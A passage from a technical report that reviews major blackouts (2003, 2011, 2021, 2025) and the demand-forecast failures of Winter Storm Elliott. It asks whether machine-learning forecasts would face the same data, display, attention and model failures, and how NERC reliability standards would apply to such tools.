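5. Attention: somebody notices the result and believes it.
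6. Authority to act: that person can order a remedy, and there is time for it to work.

### August 2003: the north-eastern blackout

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in the area of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio whose reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). The table is based on the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

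| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's state estimator gives a result with too large an error, because it treats a disconnected line as in service |
| 13:07 | | A MISO analyst has corrected the error, but forgets to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on and goes to lunch |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generator near Cleveland trips | FirstEnergy does not run a contingency analysis |
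| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips | MISO's state estimator does not receive the line's new status |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 14:40 | | MISO staff restart the automatic runs, but the estimator cannot find a solution |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips at 44 per cent of its rating | FirstEnergy's operators get no alarm |
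| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and trips at 88 per cent | FirstEnergy's operators get no alarm |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree and trips for good at 93 per cent of its emergency rating | MISO obtains its first contingency results since the early afternoon |
| 15:42 | Smaller lines around Akron are overloading and tripping | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that the screens are not updating |
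| 16:04 | | MISO's tools are fully back in automatic operation |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips at more than 120 per cent of its rating, and the cascade spreads beyond Ohio | |

Even a perfect overload forecast would not have predicted the first three FirstEnergy line failures in the table, because all three lines were within their emergency ratings when they hit trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Contingency analysis could have predicted the effects of the next loss. According to the investigators' simulations, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies just before 15:05. After the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, because losing Hanna–Juniper would have pushed another line above its emergency limit and losing the Perry nuclear unit would have pushed two lines above theirs.

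Nobody at FirstEnergy calculated this. Hanna–Juniper tripped 26 minutes later, so a contingency analysis run promptly after 15:05 would have given the operators some time to prepare for it.

FirstEnergy did have contingency analysis software. Its state estimator ran every 30 minutes, but the automatic contingency analysis had caused problems since its installation in 1995, so staff ran it manually when they had doubts about the grid. The Task Force concluded that the contingency model was probably running that afternoon and that nobody consulted it. The investigators did not determine whether the model was receiving accurate information about which equipment was in service, so the results that staff failed to check might have been wrong.

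### How the alarms failed without anyone noticing

FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event. It raised no further alarms, and FirstEnergy had no separate alarm to warn operators that the program had stopped. The rest of the system kept collecting mostly valid measurements, so an operator who knew about the failure could have searched the displays by hand. Instead, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was operating normally.

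FirstEnergy's operators also dismissed outside evidence because they had received no alarms. At 14:32, the neighbouring utility American Electric Power (AEP) called about a brief trip of the Star–South Canton line, but FirstEnergy had no record of it. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that its equipment had confirmed the trip, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that without alarms he saw no problem. AEP's staff then began to wonder whether their own reading was a "fluke". Psychologists have produced the same error of omission in simulators, but in this case staff at two companies drew conclusions from the absence of alarms at one.

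An automatic page alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff when the main server failed at 14:41 and again when its backup failed at 14:54. They restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. They did not learn of the alarm problem until 15:42, when an operator told them, "I think we've got something seriously sick." By then FirstEnergy had been without alarms for almost an hour and a half.

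MISO could not fill the gap. Its state estimator failed to solve because its model still showed the tripped southern Ohio line carrying power, which did not match the measured flows. At 15:09, an engineer suggested this line was the cause, but a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. About 20 minutes later, MISO telephoned PJM, the line's reliability coordinator, to check. MISO's alarms recorded the breakers opening on FirstEnergy's lines, but operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the events. They discovered the loss of Harding–Chamberlin that evening, while reviewing the log.

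The official account describes MISO's contingency analysis as effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, but a sidebar lists several hundred predicted violations around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's grid. If the sidebar is right, MISO's operators had some warnings but would have had to pick out the urgent ones from among hundreds.

### Different limits for the same line

The companies also disagreed about how much power the Sammis–Star line could carry. FirstEnergy used a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA) in both normal and emergency conditions, while MISO, PJM and AEP used an emergency limit of 1,076 MVA. A flow of 1,100 MVA would therefore have been 84 per cent of FirstEnergy's limit and 102 per cent of the others' emergency limit. At 15:56, PJM called to say that the line appeared to be above its emergency limit, and FirstEnergy could not confirm this, possibly in part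 because the companies used different limits.

FirstEnergy's operators could have disconnected customers, but for most of the afternoon they did not know that they needed to. MISO had a limited view of FirstEnergy's grid and lacked a signed agreement giving it clear authority over the company. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have averted the wider blackout, but no one ordered the cut.

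The recommendations dealt with tools and people together:

- Operators should have at least five days of emergency training a year, using realistic simulations. FirstEnergy's operators had learned mainly on the job and had no simulator training.
- Operators and computer staff should learn to recognise when automated systems are behaving abnormally.
- Independent testers should check control-room computer systems every year.
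- MISO's computer staff should not make changes that affect monitoring tools without the operators' knowledge and consent.
- Grid companies should compare their models with what the grid actually did, and calculate line ratings by clear, common rules.

The investigators found that FirstEnergy and MISO had broken several of the voluntary rules then in force. North America later adopted mandatory standards.

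### September 2011: a correct warning on a hidden screen

On 8 September 2011, an 11-minute disturbance cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California, Mexico. This time the contingency software was working at the Imperial Irrigation District, the utility in south-eastern California where the trouble spread first.

FERC and NERC (2012), the US federal energy regulator and the reliability organisation, found that the software had shown a serious problem 44 minutes before the disturbance began. Two transformers at the Coachella Valley substation were each carrying about 83 per cent of their normal rating, and the software calculated that if one failed, the other would overload enough for its protective relay to disconnect it. The operator was not monitoring the results, the display was not visible, and its alarms made no sound.

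The first failure was in Arizona, where a 500-kilovolt line tripped at 15:27:39 after a technician, interrupted by several conversations about a later task, skipped a step in a switching procedure. The line had been carrying about 1,400 MW towards San Diego, well below its limit of 1,800 MW. Its power moved to other routes, including the Imperial Irrigation District's lower-voltage network. The load on both Coachella Valley transformers jumped to 130 per cent of their normal rating, and their relays disconnected them within 40 seconds.

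The hidden warning was therefore correct about the transformers' vulnerability, although it concerned a different first failure. FERC and NERC concluded that the operator could have reduced the damage by lowering the load on the transformers in advance. They simulated one possible remedy by adding 600 MW of generation near the Californian end of the route and removing the same amount in Arizona. In the simulation, each transformer reached about 111 per cent of its normal rating after the loss of the line, slightly above the emergency rating of 110 per cent but well below the 127 per cent at which the relays would act.

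The utility's own studies had shown no effect on the transformers from losing the Arizona line. Several companies' studies left out parts of neighbouring grids and much of the equipment below 100 kilovolts. The Coachella Valley transformers connected a 230-kilovolt network to a 92-kilovolt one, so the companies did not treat them as part of the main transmission system, even though power for San Diego could flow through them.

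In this case, one warning existed but was not on screen and went unnoticed. The studies failed to give another warning because their model did not adequately represent the surrounding grid. Since the blackout, the utility has required the results to stay on screen, which fixes only the problem of the missed warning.

### Why the operators had so little time

Once the transformers had tripped, the written plan was too slow to help. The utility expected a third transformer, at Ramon, to overload next, and planned to start gas turbines to relieve it. The fastest turbines needed about ten minutes to reach full output, but the Ramon transformer tripped after about four.

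Even those four minutes were the result of an error. The utility intended its relay to trip the transformer at 120 per cent of its normal rating, but the relay was set to 207 per cent. With the intended setting, the transformer would have tripped almost immediately. A forecast that used that setting would have correctly predicted the trip, but too early.

Meters on the Coachella Valley transformers also stopped giving accurate readings three seconds after the Arizona line tripped, because the load exceeded the top of the metering scale. Software using those readings could have underestimated the overload without any sign that a meter had failed.

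Other control rooms saw parts of the event but misjudged the time available. Operators at Arizona Public Service, which ran the 500-kilovolt line, told the reliability coordinator they could reconnect it within minutes. They did not know that the voltage waves at its two ends were too far out of step for the equipment to allow this. The coordinator noticed the loss of the Coachella Valley transformers but focused on when the line would return and issued no orders. At 15:35, California's grid operator believed it had 30 minutes and called on a 50 MW power station that needed 20 minutes to start. Roughly three minutes later, an automatic scheme disconnected San Diego from the lines to its north because they were carrying too much current. The area lost all power in less than 30 seconds.

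### January 2021: the busbar coupler at Ernestinovo

On 8 January 2021, the grid of continental Europe split into two parts. According to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), a preliminary account by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, the events began when a 400-kilovolt busbar coupler at Ernestinovo in Croatia tripped because the current through it was too high.

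The coupler is the switch between two busbars. When it opened, the lines running north-west stayed connected to one busbar and the lines running south-east to the other, so power could no longer cross the substation. It moved to neighbouring lines and overloaded them. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, a line in Serbia tripped at 14:04:48.9, further lines followed, and the separation was complete at 14:05:08.6. The split was complete less than 20 seconds after the Serbian line tripped, so a warning would have had to come before the coupler opened.

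Contingency analysis can miss an overloaded coupler because many grid models represent a substation as a single bus when the coupler between its busbars is closed. For example, if three lines each bring 500 MW to one busbar and three more lines each take 500 MW away from the second busbar, all 1,500 MW must pass through the coupler. A model that merges the busbars gives the correct flow on every line, but it leaves out the coupler and so cannot show an overload there.

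The same model can also understate the worst contingency. If the list contains only lines, transformers and generators, the largest single loss it covers at this substation is a 500 MW line, but opening the coupler interrupts 1,500 MW. The grid could therefore pass the calculation for every item on the list and still not survive the loss of the coupler, a single switch.

The security calculations could have given a full warning at Ernestinovo only if they compared the coupler's current with its protection setting and simulated the loss of the coupler. If they did neither, the model and the list of cases were at fault, but if they did both, investigators would have to examine the input data, the display and the operators' response. The coupler tripped first, but that does not establish which of these happened.

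The consequences were much milder than in 2003 or 2011. *Continental Europe electricity system separation incident 8 January 2021 next steps* (2021), from ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, reports no major effect on consumers' supply and credits swift coordination among the transmission companies. The investigators still made 22 recommendations.

### April 2025: a blackout driven by voltage

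At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The final investigation, summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, attributes this to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and rapid reductions in generators' output. Reactive power moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work, and a surplus of it raises the voltage. In Spain, voltages rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another.

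In a simplified example of such a cascade, several power stations each hold the voltage down by one percentage point and disconnect automatically if the voltage exceeds 110 per cent of nominal. The voltage is 109.5 per cent when one station trips for some other reason. It rises to 110.5 per cent, above the others' limit, so they begin to trip too, and each trip raises the voltage further.

No line has to be overloaded for this to happen. Losing a power station reduces the flow on the lines that carried its output, and lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage further. A tool that predicted only overloads could therefore have shown the falling flows as an improvement. It might have flagged the lines from France once imports rose to replace the lost generation, but by then the cascade would already have started.

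Forecasting voltages would have been more relevant, and ordinary contingency analysis calculates them. But a steady-state calculation would not have followed the oscillations and rapid changes in this blackout. Its accuracy also depends on how power stations actually control voltage. ENTSO-E found gaps in that control and differences in how it was done, so a model that assumed uniform, effective control would have been too optimistic. Similarly, when the Task Force reviewed earlier North American outages, it found that in most of them generators had supplied less reactive power than the operators' models assumed.

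In 2025, an overload forecast would have failed at the model, because the model would have predicted the wrong quantity. The main findings are about physical control, which no forecast could have supplied. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president considered the problem to be voltage control, not renewable energy.

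### Whether an AI forecast would face the same breaks

The table classifies the main breaks and considers a machine-learning forecast in the same position.

| Event | Broken link | Would an AI forecast face it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, MISO | Input data: a tripped line was still marked as in service | Yes, if it used the same line status |
| 2003, FirstEnergy | Display: the alarm program had stopped | Yes, if its warnings went through the same program |
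| 2003, FirstEnergy | Attention: nobody consulted the contingency analysis | Yes |
| 2003, MISO | Authority to act: MISO had no clear power over FirstEnergy | Yes |
| 2011, Imperial Irrigation District | Display and attention: the warning was on a hidden screen with silent alarms | Yes |
| 2011, several companies | Model: studies left out parts of the surrounding grid | Yes, if engineers trained it on the same studies; measurements from neighbours could help |
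| 2021, Ernestinovo | Model and list of cases, if the calculations left out the coupler | Yes, if its grid model merged the busbars |
| 2025, Spain and Portugal | Model: an overload forecast does not predict rising voltage | Yes; a voltage forecast would need suitable data and examples |

Bad input data could be harder to notice with an AI forecasting tool than with the conventional one. MISO's state estimator could not find a solution while the line status was wrong, and this failure eventually led staff to the error. A neural network normally produces an answer for any input of the right form, so it might have returned a complete set of plausible flows despite the wrong line status. Checking that power balances at every bus would not necessarily reveal the mistake, because the flows could balance in a grid model with the wrong line status. The software would also need to compare its predictions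 with measured flows and stop issuing forecasts when the two disagreed.

Past outcomes can also mislead a learned model. The Arizona line had tripped several times before September 2011, most recently on 7 July, without causing a cascade, so a model trained only on those outcomes could have learned that losing the line was harmless. The danger depended on how much power the line was carrying and how much generation was running in California. A physics calculation that included both grids could have shown this without data from an earlier disaster. The Iberian blackout is a more extreme example. ENTSO-E calls it the first of its kind, so historical data would have contained no earlier case.

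More data could help with some of the other breaks. A tool that received measurements from both FirstEnergy and AEP might have detected that only one company had recorded a trip on their shared line. A simpler remedy would have been for FirstEnergy's computers to send a harmless test alarm to the control room every minute. The operators could then have noticed its absence soon after 14:14. An AI warning system needs the same kind of test, carried through to the operator's screen, because a server can report that a program is running even when its warnings aren't reaching the operator.

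### What blackout reports cannot show

Because investigators know how the day ended, they can pick out the telephone calls that mattered, whereas an operator at the time hears them among routine calls. The records can also be ambiguous. One FirstEnergy operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell whether he wrote the entry then or added it later. If he wrote it then, the failure was partly one of communication within the control room; otherwise, he may have known no more than his colleagues.

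Better instruments reduce this problem but do not remove it. In 2003, many recorders had no common clock, so the investigators had to work out the order of events from thousands of separate items. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, there were too few synchronised sensors to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the 2025 Iberian blackout.

Claims about what would have prevented a blackout depend on simulation. The Task Force simulated a 1,000 MW cut in demand before 15:41 and found that it would have reduced the load on the Star–South Canton line from 91 to 81 per cent of its emergency rating. But the line had already touched a tree and was about to do so again, so the investigators could not say that the cut would have kept it in service.

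Blackout reports also leave out the days when the same weakness did no harm. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before August 2003 without causing a blackout. The failure on the afternoon of the August 2003 blackout was dangerous because it coincided with problems with trees, missing generation and an unavailable regional tool. A single case can show that a weakness contributed to a blackout, but not how often that weakness leads to one.

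Blackout reviews also do not count the failures that checks prevented. In an invented example, contingency analysis gives a region's operators 1,000 correct warnings a year. They deal with 995 and miss five, one of which ends in a blackout. The review of that blackout describes a missed warning, so someone who read only such reviews might conclude that operators usually miss warnings, when in this example they miss 0.5 per cent. Reviews of four blackouts therefore cannot show whether human checking catches most errors or only a few.

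The record occasionally includes a success. On 2 July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and the resulting disturbance affected two million people across the western United States, Canada and Mexico. Similar conditions and initiating events occurred the next day, but when the voltage began to collapse around Boise, an operator disconnected some customers by hand and contained the disturbance. The comparison is imperfect because the previous day's events may have prepared the operator.

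## Storm reviews: demand forecasts that failed in extreme cold

After a severe winter storm, reviewers can compare demand forecasts with metered demand and state the error in megawatts. The main case in this section is Winter Storm Elliott, which crossed the eastern United States from 21 to 26 December 2022.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Grid companies knew severe cold was coming. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) notes that the National Weather Service warned of it on 14 December, nine days before the worst of the storm. Many balancing authorities aim to keep their forecast errors near or below 3 per cent, but most of those at the centre of the storm significantly underestimated peak demand on 23 and 24 December.

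PJM's error in forecasting daily peak demand exceeded 3 per cent only once between 1 and 23 December, on the 23rd. The table gives its forecasts for that day, from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), and one for the next morning, from slides published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers.

| Forecast | Predicted (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
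| 23 December peak, original forecast | 124,600 | 136,010 | 11,410 MW too low (8.4%) |
| 23 December peak, after staff raised it | 127,000 | 136,010 | 9,010 MW too low (6.6%) |
| 24 December, 8 a.m., as forecast at 5:45 a.m. the day before | 119,745 | about 130,000 | more than 10,000 MW too low (8.6%) |

As in the earlier back-test example, a monthly average would have hidden this failure. Silverstein, an expert quoted by S&P Global, says "what matters is not the mean but the misses" and therefore calls the average error a "wholly inappropriate" measure.

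PJM got through the storm without cutting off customers, but several grid operators in the south-east together disconnected more than 5,400 MW of demand at various times. FERC and NERC describe this as the largest controlled load shedding in the history of the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that covers most of eastern North America. Breakdowns at power stations contributed much more to the shortage than forecast errors did. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable.

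### Why past data misled the forecasters

PJM buys hourly weather forecasts for 28 weather stations from three companies and averages them, giving more weight to the companies that have performed better. Several models trained on three years of data then each forecast demand, and PJM combines their forecasts in another weighted average, which it updates every hour. Staff check the result against recent errors and each model's known weaknesses, and agree any correction with the control room.

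PJM does not say whether these were machine-learning models. Engineers "train" neural networks on past data, but many also use the word for fitting an ordinary regression. FERC and NERC compared the forecasts by company and by how many days ahead they were issued, not by type of model. Elliott is therefore evidence about forecasts based on past data in general, and these documents do not support calling it a failure of AI.

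The demand was not extreme for a winter day. Before the season, PJM had estimated a 50% chance that the winter's highest peak would exceed 136,867 MW, and the peak on 23 December was slightly lower. But demand that high was unusual just before Christmas, when schools and many businesses close. Christmas Eve also fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016, so three years of training data contained no example.

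Temperatures in PJM's area also fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours on 23 December, the sharpest drop in a decade, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. Demand normally falls overnight, but in the early hours of 24 December it stayed above 120,000 MW. PJM says this was about 40,000 MW above the next-highest overnight minimum of the past decade, presumably comparing the same date in other years. Its staff also considered whether a switch to electric heating had made the models outdated, but found no sign of a significant change.

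PJM's past experience led it to correct its forecasts in the wrong direction. In earlier years, its holiday forecasts had more often been too high than too low, so the forecasting team had strengthened its procedures for lowering them. Those procedures were based on holidays that were mostly much milder.

### How the error reduced PJM's options

At the start of 23 December, PJM believed it had about 158,000 MW of capacity for a forecast peak of 127,000 MW, a margin of 31,000 MW. The forecast error reduced this margin by 9,010 MW. Power-station outages then rose from about 13,400 MW at 5 a.m. to about 33,000 MW at 6 p.m., which removed roughly another 19,600 MW and left about 2,400 MW. This figure is approximate because PJM's capacity estimate relied on information from generating companies, much of which turned out to be wrong.

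A correct demand forecast would have shown PJM a day earlier that its margin was 22,000 MW rather than 31,000 MW, though it would not have fixed any broken power stations. Because the margin looked so large, PJM did not call on power stations that take a long time to start, or recall others from maintenance. By the evening of the 23rd, about 3,000 MW of slow-starting generation could no longer be ready in time. Another 1,692 MW was under maintenance that PJM could interrupt only with 72 hours' notice, so even an accurate day-ahead forecast would have come too late for those units.

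That left PJM with only fast remedies. It began cutting exports shortly after 4 p.m., and from 5:05 p.m. its north-eastern neighbours supplied 1,500 MW of shared reserves. At 5:30 p.m., it ordered generators to exceed their normal maximum output and called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use in an emergency. The shortage also carried over into the next day. PJM normally uses spare electricity overnight to pump water back up into its pumped-storage reservoirs, but that night it had none. By the morning peak, about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable.

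PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) describes the 30 recommendations from PJM's review as action items for the company and its members. PJM also committed to identifying the conditions that should trigger larger reserves before the day begins. According to the American Public Power Association, the FERC and NERC team listed demand forecasting among the recurring themes from earlier storm inquiries. NERC's assessment for the winter of 2025–26, also summarised by the association, still warned balancing authorities that short-term forecasts may underestimate demand in extreme cold.

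### Winter 2026: fewer failures, but not clearly better forecasts

In September 2026, FERC and NERC published the *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*, which covers Winter Storms Fern and Gianna. The grid came through both storms without significant disruption. In its announcement, FERC credits lessons from earlier storms, early commitments by generators, better preparation and awareness of conditions, NERC's cold-weather standards, and emergency orders that made more generation available. It does not credit better demand forecasts, and it lists "Improved load forecasting" among the improvements still needed.

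PJM's forecasts for Fern were wrong in the opposite direction. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, reports that PJM expected demand to pass its winter record and reach at least about 147,000 MW. Demand stayed below 140,000 MW, so the error was at least 7,000 MW, or 5 per cent of actual demand. The presentation does not state how far ahead the forecast was issued, so this figure is not strictly comparable with those for Elliott. RTO Insider's *load forecast error* news page reports that PJM officials called the errors relatively high, and that the error for hourly peaks in November 2025 had been only 1.17 per cent.

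PJM suggested that the error arose because the weather was much warmer than forecast and because buildings closed during the storm. Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026) reports the same explanation from the company's own review. Engineers can separate the two causes by rerunning the demand model with the actual temperatures. If the error almost disappears, the weather forecast caused it, and a better demand model would have made little difference. If most of the error remains, the model was missing something about customers' behaviour.

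Texas had a similar problem with customers' behaviour. ERCOT (2026) estimated that large customers reduced their demand during Fern by about 9,000 MW, including 4,200 MW in oil and gas and 4,100 MW in cryptocurrency mining. It estimated that the Monday morning peak would have been 84,558 MW without those reductions, which implies an actual peak of roughly 75,600 MW. ERCOT was still analysing why its forecast had differed from the outcome. A model using only temperature and calendar data could not have predicted the reductions.

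PJM's forecasts did not improve steadily from storm to storm. In January 2024, demand peaked at 134,777 MW, almost as high as during Elliott, and the forecast error stayed within the 3 per cent threshold, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024). That peak came on an ordinary Wednesday. Two years later, when closures were widespread, the error was large again.

Early scheduling is a better-supported explanation for the smoother winter of 2026. PJM told power stations to prepare before the normal day-ahead market, because some need 48 hours to start and others cannot start in severe cold. Fuel-related outages peaked at about 1,600 MW during Fern, compared with 9,500 MW during Elliott, and Romero Luna attributes the fall to PJM's more cautious approach since Elliott. Outages from equipment problems also fell, from 28,000 to 18,000 MW. Howland (2026) adds in *Unplanned power plant outages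 fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* that power transfers between regions helped to avoid planned blackouts. There is too little evidence to judge how much manual corrections contributed. Doing so would require the forecasts from before and after each correction.

This caution was expensive. Over ten days, PJM paid $805 million in "uplift", which compensates power stations when market prices do not cover the cost of running as instructed. That is about $27 for each megawatt-hour customers used in that period. Over-forecasting caused only part of this cost, since gas was also exceptionally expensive and some units had to keep running for days once started.

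### When manual correction helps and when it harms

PJM's staff made two important judgements during Winter Storm Elliott, one helpful and one harmful. The helpful one came on 22 December, when forecasters and control-room staff raised the next day's forecast by 2,400 MW, which removed about a fifth of the error. The increase could have been much larger. The original forecast may already have included a downward adjustment for the holiday, so the comparison does not show how accurate the models would have been without human changes.

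The next day, while preparing the forecast for 24 December, the team saw that demand was running below the forecast. They concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so. But the cold front was still moving in. Demand rose throughout the day and by evening was far above the forecast.

Either a lasting holiday effect or cold that had not yet fully arrived could explain the early readings. Comparing PJM's western zones, which the front reached first, with its eastern ones might have helped to show which explanation was right. Before dawn on 23 December, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a neighbouring grid operator, declared the most serious level of energy emergency, and at 6:30 a.m. PJM was sending it emergency power. This was a reason to be wary of a low forecast, although it did not prove that demand would be high in PJM's area, because the Tennessee Valley Authority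 was also losing power stations.

A manual correction is most likely to help when people have information that was not in the model's inputs, such as announced school and office closures. Before Fern, that information would have justified lowering the forecast. A correction is more likely to do harm when people extrapolate from a few hours of readings while the weather is changing, or reuse an adjustment that worked in milder conditions. However, the direct evidence is limited to two decisions in one company during one storm.

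Utilities could gather much better evidence by scoring every correction:

value of a correction = size of the error before it − size of the error after it.

For PJM's correction on 22 December, this gives 11,410 − 9,010 = 2,400 MW. A negative value would mean the correction made the forecast worse. Engineers should keep separate totals for ordinary days, holidays and extreme weather, because someone who improves the forecast on most days may still make it worse on the few days when accuracy matters most.

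Scoring corrections requires a record of the forecast before and after each one, who made it, and why. PJM's timeline gives the reasoning behind the mistaken judgement of 23 December, so an outsider can identify the error, but it does not give how many megawatts the judgement took off the forecast. The record should also state what evidence would show that the reason was wrong. For example, forecasters who lower a forecast because of a holiday could agree to reverse the change if demand has risen above the forecast by early afternoon.

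Forecasters should not add a safety margin to the demand forecast. Suppose they expect 130,000 MW but enter 136,000 MW to be safe. If demand then reaches 130,000 MW, the log will show an over-forecast of 6,000 MW, and a colleague may "correct" the next forecast downwards. It is clearer to forecast 130,000 MW and schedule 6,000 MW of extra reserve, with a separate reason for each. PJM and its market monitor are working to document how PJM decides to schedule power stations early.

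### Preparing for days unlike the training data

Software can warn forecasters when a day is unlike those in the training data, but it needs to check combinations of conditions. Three years of data will include cold days, Saturdays and Christmas Eves, so a program that checks each input separately might have found nothing unusual about 24 December 2022. A better program would count the past days that were similar in temperature, speed of cooling and type of day together. If it found fewer than ten, say, it could warn that the forecast was an extrapolation. The warning should lead to a specific response, such as a second forecaster's review and an earlier decision about slow-starting power stations.

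Using several forecasts helps only if they can be wrong in different ways. PJM had three weather suppliers and a set of demand models, but the models all used the same three years of history, and the same staff then applied their judgment about the holiday to the combined result. A more independent forecast might use twenty years of cold days, adjusted for growth in demand, or start from what happened in neighbouring regions that the storm had already reached. If it is 9,000 MW higher than the usual forecast, staff should find out why before averaging the two.

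The size of the reserve should reflect errors on extreme days. PJM's usual 3 per cent target would have allowed for an error of 3,810 MW in a forecast of 127,000 MW, but the actual error was 2.4 times as large. PJM had also allowed for power-station failures, but recent experience suggested that only about 5 to 10 per cent would fail in bitter cold.

Planners also need to allow for both problems at once. Suppose they want to cover a forecast error of 9,000 MW and unexpected outages of 20,000 MW. If the two were independent and followed bell-shaped distributions, a reserve with the same level of protection would be

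√(9,000² + 20,000²) ≈ 21,900 MW.

But severe cold raises demand and causes power stations to fail at the same time. If the two always rose together, the reserve would have to cover their sum, 29,000 MW. The right figure lies between the two estimates, but it is hard to determine from a handful of storms. The same shortage of extreme days limits conformal prediction.

### The lack of incidents attributed to AI

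As of early December 2026, no published review appears to attribute a grid outage, an overload or equipment loss to an AI forecast. This is weak evidence that such forecasts are safe.

Incident forms may have no question about whether AI was involved, and investigators may have no other reason to mention it. PJM's account of Elliott, for example, describes the forecasting process in some detail, but a reader can't tell whether the models were neural networks. If they were, a search for incidents involving AI would still miss the largest forecast error in this section.

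The effect of a bad forecast is also indirect. If a forecast is too low, staff schedule too few power stations, but customers lose power only if something else also goes wrong. Investigators may then record a generation shortage or a frozen valve as the cause. If operators cover the shortfall with expensive generation or imports, there may be no incident to report.

The absence of reported cases proves little. If AI forecasts had contributed to five outages, and each time there was a one-in-ten chance that a published review would identify their role, the probability that no review would mention AI would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Zero reported incidents also cannot be converted into a failure rate, because the number of control rooms that rely on such forecasts is unknown. An audit of the tools in use, like the one under way in New York, could help to supply that number.

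Incident forms could collect the missing information: whether a forecast influenced the decisions that led to the event, what type and version of model produced it, and whether anyone changed the forecast and by how much. Utilities should record the same information after large forecast errors that did no harm, because these are far more common than blackouts and show the same weaknesses.

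## Grid reliability rules and what they leave out

Grid companies in North America have to keep some records of how well their prediction tools work. NERC's mandatory standards cover how these companies assess the grid, train their operators and change critical computer systems. The federal regulator FERC approves the standards in the United States, and NERC and six regional bodies check that companies follow them. Each requirement has a "measure" that gives examples of the evidence a company could show an auditor. The requirements discussed below don't mention machine learning, but they apply to whatever tool a company uses for the task.

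An invented example helps to test the rules. A transmission company has 2,000 contingencies on its list. Every five minutes, a learned model picks the 200 that look most dangerous, and a power-flow program calculates only those. On the first of each month, the vendor retrains the model on newer data and sends a new file of neural network weights, but the program that reads the file stays the same. Nobody at the company knows that the share of harmful contingencies the model misses rose from 1 per cent in the March version to 5 per cent in the April version.

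### Real-time assessment

NERC's *TOP-001-6* sets out what transmission companies must do in real time. Under Requirement 13, they must ensure that a Real-time Assessment takes place "at least once every 30 minutes". An auditor would ask for dated computer logs or checklists showing when the assessments took place. The company in the example passes because its software runs every five minutes, and its April logs look like its March logs.

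It is less clear whether calculating 200 contingencies out of 2,000 counts as an assessment. NERC defines a Real-time Assessment as an evaluation of present conditions and those that could follow a contingency. The assessment must reflect "applicable inputs", such as equipment ratings, outages and the status of protection systems, so a model that ignored current line ratings would be hard to defend. But the definition does not prescribe a calculation method or a number of contingencies.

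Requirement 25 narrows the gap by requiring the company to use its reliability coordinator's method to decide when the grid is outside its limits. Evidence that it did so may include "contingency sets". If the coordinator's method calls for all 2,000 contingencies, the company would have to persuade an auditor that the model's quick estimate is an adequate assessment of the other 1,800.

The table applies five more requirements of TOP-001 to the example.

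| Requirement | Evidence an auditor could ask for | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| 9: tell the coordinator about planned outages of assessment tools, and unplanned ones of "30 minutes or more" | Logs, recordings or messages | Applies if the model stops, but not if it keeps running and gives worse answers |
| 12: "not operate outside any identified" critical limit for longer than the time allowed | Logs of each breach and its duration | Applies whatever the model predicted, but only to limits that someone has identified |
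| 14: "initiate its Operating Plan" when monitoring or an assessment identifies a breach | Logs showing when the company started the plan | Does not apply to an overload that the model missed, because nobody has identified it |
| 16: give operators "authority to approve planned outages and maintenance" of assessment tools | A written procedure | Lets operators delay a planned installation, but leaves open whether swapping a weights file counts as maintenance |
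| 18: "operate to the most limiting parameter" when limits differ | Operator logs and recordings | Makes operators use the lower of two ratings, but does not make anyone check the ratings in the training data |

Requirement 14 can oblige the company to act on a warning, even a false one, but creates no duty when an event is missed. Requirement 1 is broader, since the company must "act to maintain the reliability" of its area at all times. However, an auditor could apply it to a missed overload only after somebody had discovered the miss.

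### Plans for the next day

TOP-002 covers operational planning. Transmission companies must analyse whether the next day's planned operations would take the grid outside its limits, and prepare plans for any problems they find. Balancing authorities must plan for the expected demand and reserves. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) approved additional duties for severe cold, including having a method for forecasting conditions hour by hour over five days.

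If the company also used its screening model for the next day's plan, an auditor could ask for the analysis and the resulting plans. TOP-002 does not set a maximum forecast error, so a balancing authority would not breach it merely by underestimating peak demand by 8 per cent, as PJM initially did during Winter Storm Elliott.

### The quality of data and analysis

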